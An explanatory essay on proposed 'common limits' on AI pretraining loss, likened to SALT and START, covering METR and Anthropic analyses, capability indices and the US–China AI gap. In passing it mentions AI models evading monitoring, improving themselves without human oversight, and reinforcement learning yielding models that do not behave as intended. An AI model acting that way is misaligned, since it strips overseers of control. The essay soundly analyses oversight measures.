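Under Pachocki's proposal, each company could adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. It would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. These limits would rise only when safety research made enough progress, whereas the ceilings in SALT and START changed on fixed dates.

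The proposal applies to companies and does not try to make OpenAI and Anthropic equal, or the United States and China. If a leading company stopped at a limit, its competitors could keep going until they reached the same limit. The proposal is a voluntary pledge, so it is closer to the declarations on sea-launched cruise missiles than to a treaty.

Staff at METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, welcomed the publication. One, Ajeya Cotra, called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Another, writing personally as Tenobrus, was unsure perplexity was the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on loss would take account of those gains, which a cap on training operations would not reflect.

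### How fast loss is falling

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

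The factor of seven is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. OpenAI acknowledges its test sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. One of his concerns is that the test text is code and recent models have trained on more code.

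In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) offers another, less dramatic explanation for the change. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once, so much of the apparent acceleration was OpenAI catching up.

Anthropic's data partly support this explanation. After Anthropic published its own curve, METR added that Anthropic's loss also seemed to be falling faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thought this might be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. Catching up therefore probably explains part of OpenAI's change, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss also seemed to fall faster.

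Broader measures of capability show no matching change. In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers noted that neither METR's own index nor one by Epoch AI had departed from its trend by then. They suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores while loss hardly changes. Their explanation is a hypothesis, but the discrepancy is a reason not to treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in the pace of AI progress.

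### What loss misses

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and explained why he thought loss was not a sufficient basis for limits. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column shows Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which combines scores on many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
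|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their index scores are more than 15 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but scores 12 points below o3. The differences are smaller among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

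These comparisons illustrate Kaplan's main objection, that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. SALT II's type rule counted a missile according to the most capable form in which it had flown. A limit on pretraining loss would do nearly the opposite, because it would measure a model before the training stage that adds many of its abilities.

He also objects that developers can change the loss through choices about training and test format, so a lower loss need not mean a more capable model. This matters little when a company uses loss for its own research, but much more when crossing a certain value would force the company to stop.

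His remaining objection is that a cap would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that this method has its own alignment problems, as it can produce models that don't behave as their developers intend. Companies could also spend the pause finding better ways to train.

The shift from pretraining to later stages of training was under way well before anyone proposed a cap. Pretraining loss changed little between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, so most of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. A cap would leave companies free to continue this shift, just as SALT I left the United States and the Soviet Union free to continue a move to MIRVs that had already begun.

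Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a cap would still allow. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one and fitted a linear model to predict index scores from loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52 percent of the second, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent.

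Ivanov considers it far from certain that the result carries over to the leading American companies. If it does, capping loss could slow progress by about half at most. The effect would probably be smaller, since companies under a cap would put more effort into the methods it did not limit. Ivanov points out that halving the speed may still be worthwhile, and could even be about the right amount of slowing. He also found that models ranked similarly whether he tested them on code, web pages or other text, so despite Ord's concern, OpenAI's choice of code may not matter much.

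Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic had already published related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including the share of its research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Kaplan wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and these measures are closer to that than loss is. But a limit needs a number or some other clear test, and oversight is much harder to quantify precisely than loss.

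### Two companies, two test texts

Pachocki wanted a measure for comparing developers, but the published figures do not yet allow that. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own code, and some code is more predictable, so a loss of 0.80 at one company could represent a better or worse model than 0.80 at the other. Anthropic would not know when it had entered the range of 0.68 to 0.70, because that range applies only to losses measured on OpenAI's test text.

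The units may differ too. O'Shei (2026) explains in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that loss depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company's tokenizer splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Some readers wondered whether OpenAI had corrected its series for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

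The problem of units is fairly easy to solve. An analyst can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Agreeing on a test text is harder. If the text is public, a model may be trained on it, and its score will partly measure memory. Ivanov used text that appeared after all his models had finished training, but a lasting agreement would need a steady supply of new text. A trusted third party could keep the text secret, but would also need access to each company's unreleased models.

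Kaplan holds that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable, not their levels. Comparing even the slopes requires care, because loss may be able to fall further on one text than on another.

The SALT II data base was much better suited to comparison than model loss is, because both governments used the same definitions and could check each other's launcher counts by satellite. An outsider cannot calculate the loss of a model that its developer keeps private.

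AI companies also have more to lose from disclosure than the Soviet Union did. American officials could already see most of what the Soviet figures described, whereas details of how a company trains its models could help competitors catch up. This concern limited what METR could publish in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled every question.

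### Building an index from many tests

Outsiders can test any model that the public can use, usually with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Weak models all score near zero on a given benchmark and strong ones near 100 percent, so it can distinguish only the models in between. As models improve, a single benchmark is therefore useful only for a short time.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale covering about 200 models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses this approach, which adapts a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

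Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises from there. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the known results together, then rescales the capability numbers so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

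This method avoids one weakness of composite judgements such as the Soviet correlation of forces, because the data determine how much each benchmark counts. But people still choose the benchmarks, and the method assumes that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very capable in its own field. A model that is dangerous in one field could therefore stay below a limit set on the general index.

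A common objection is that the index only ranks models and does not measure the distance between them. Epoch says that a score means nothing by itself, but that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That claim depends on the formula, because another S-shaped curve might fit the same results about as well and put the models in nearly the same order, but with different gaps between them. The index is therefore better evidence that o3 is more capable than GPT-4o than of how much more capable it is. Epoch offers one outside check. When it launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as METR measures it.

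A model's score can also change without any new training, because Epoch recalculates the whole scale as new results arrive. A model just under a treaty limit could therefore end up over it. Negotiators could prevent this by fixing the list of benchmarks, but models would eventually reach the top scores, and developers would have a strong reason to train for those tests.

Different versions of the index can also give the same model different scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of unofficial notes, Anthropic adapted Epoch's method and added many benchmarks of its own, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI gives o3 a score of 147, with a 90 percent interval of 145.3 to 148.5. Anthropic gives it 149, just above that interval.

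A graph of the index's best score at each date can also make one company's improvement look like a change across the industry. Epoch found that the best available score rose by 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, also on LessWrong, argues that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, which pulled ahead of everyone else. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025.

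### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Most published estimates of the AI gap between the United States and China compare benchmark results. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on ChinaTechNews.com, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026. The gap had been 9 percent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

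The percentage gap between two models depends heavily on how difficult the tests are. The table uses Epoch's formula to compare two hypothetical models with index scores of 150 and 140. ARC-AGI is a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The easy test is also hypothetical, with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope as ARC-AGI.

| Measure | Stronger model | Weaker model |
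|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 72% | 25% |
| WeirdML | 59% | 39% |
| Easy test | 99.8% | 98.5% |

The same two models are 47 percentage points apart on ARC-AGI and about one point apart on the easy test.

ARC-AGI separates them so widely because its difficulty, about 145, lies between their two scores. At 14 points a year, the weaker model would need about nine months to catch up. A report that a gap has shrunk from 10 percent to 3 percent may therefore mean that Chinese developers are catching up, that the tests have become too easy, or both.

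Ivanov's figures suggest the opposite trend from Bloomberg's. He finds that the best open-weight models improve by 13.3 index points a year, while Epoch's trend for the best models of any kind is 16.6. The leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so if both trends continued, the gap would widen by about three points a year. This estimate is rough because some open-weight models are American and the two trends may cover different periods.

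Benchmarks may also make Chinese models look closer than they are. Epoch reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models train more aggressively for benchmarks, in which case benchmark scores would understate the gap between open-weight and private models. Public rankings also omit unreleased models, such as the internal one on OpenAI's loss chart.

Measures of hardware show a far larger American lead. Colossus 2, for example, has 14 times the computing power of Horinger. The two kinds of measure are compatible, since Bloomberg's analysts think Chinese companies get more out of less computing power and may give up some performance to do so. But an official could cite an accurate figure to argue either that China was almost level or that it was far behind.

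Outsiders cannot yet use loss to compare the leading American and Chinese models. Anyone with enough hardware can measure the loss of a Chinese open-weight model if the developer has also released the pretrained version. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine. For the leading American models, outsiders must rely on what the companies publish.
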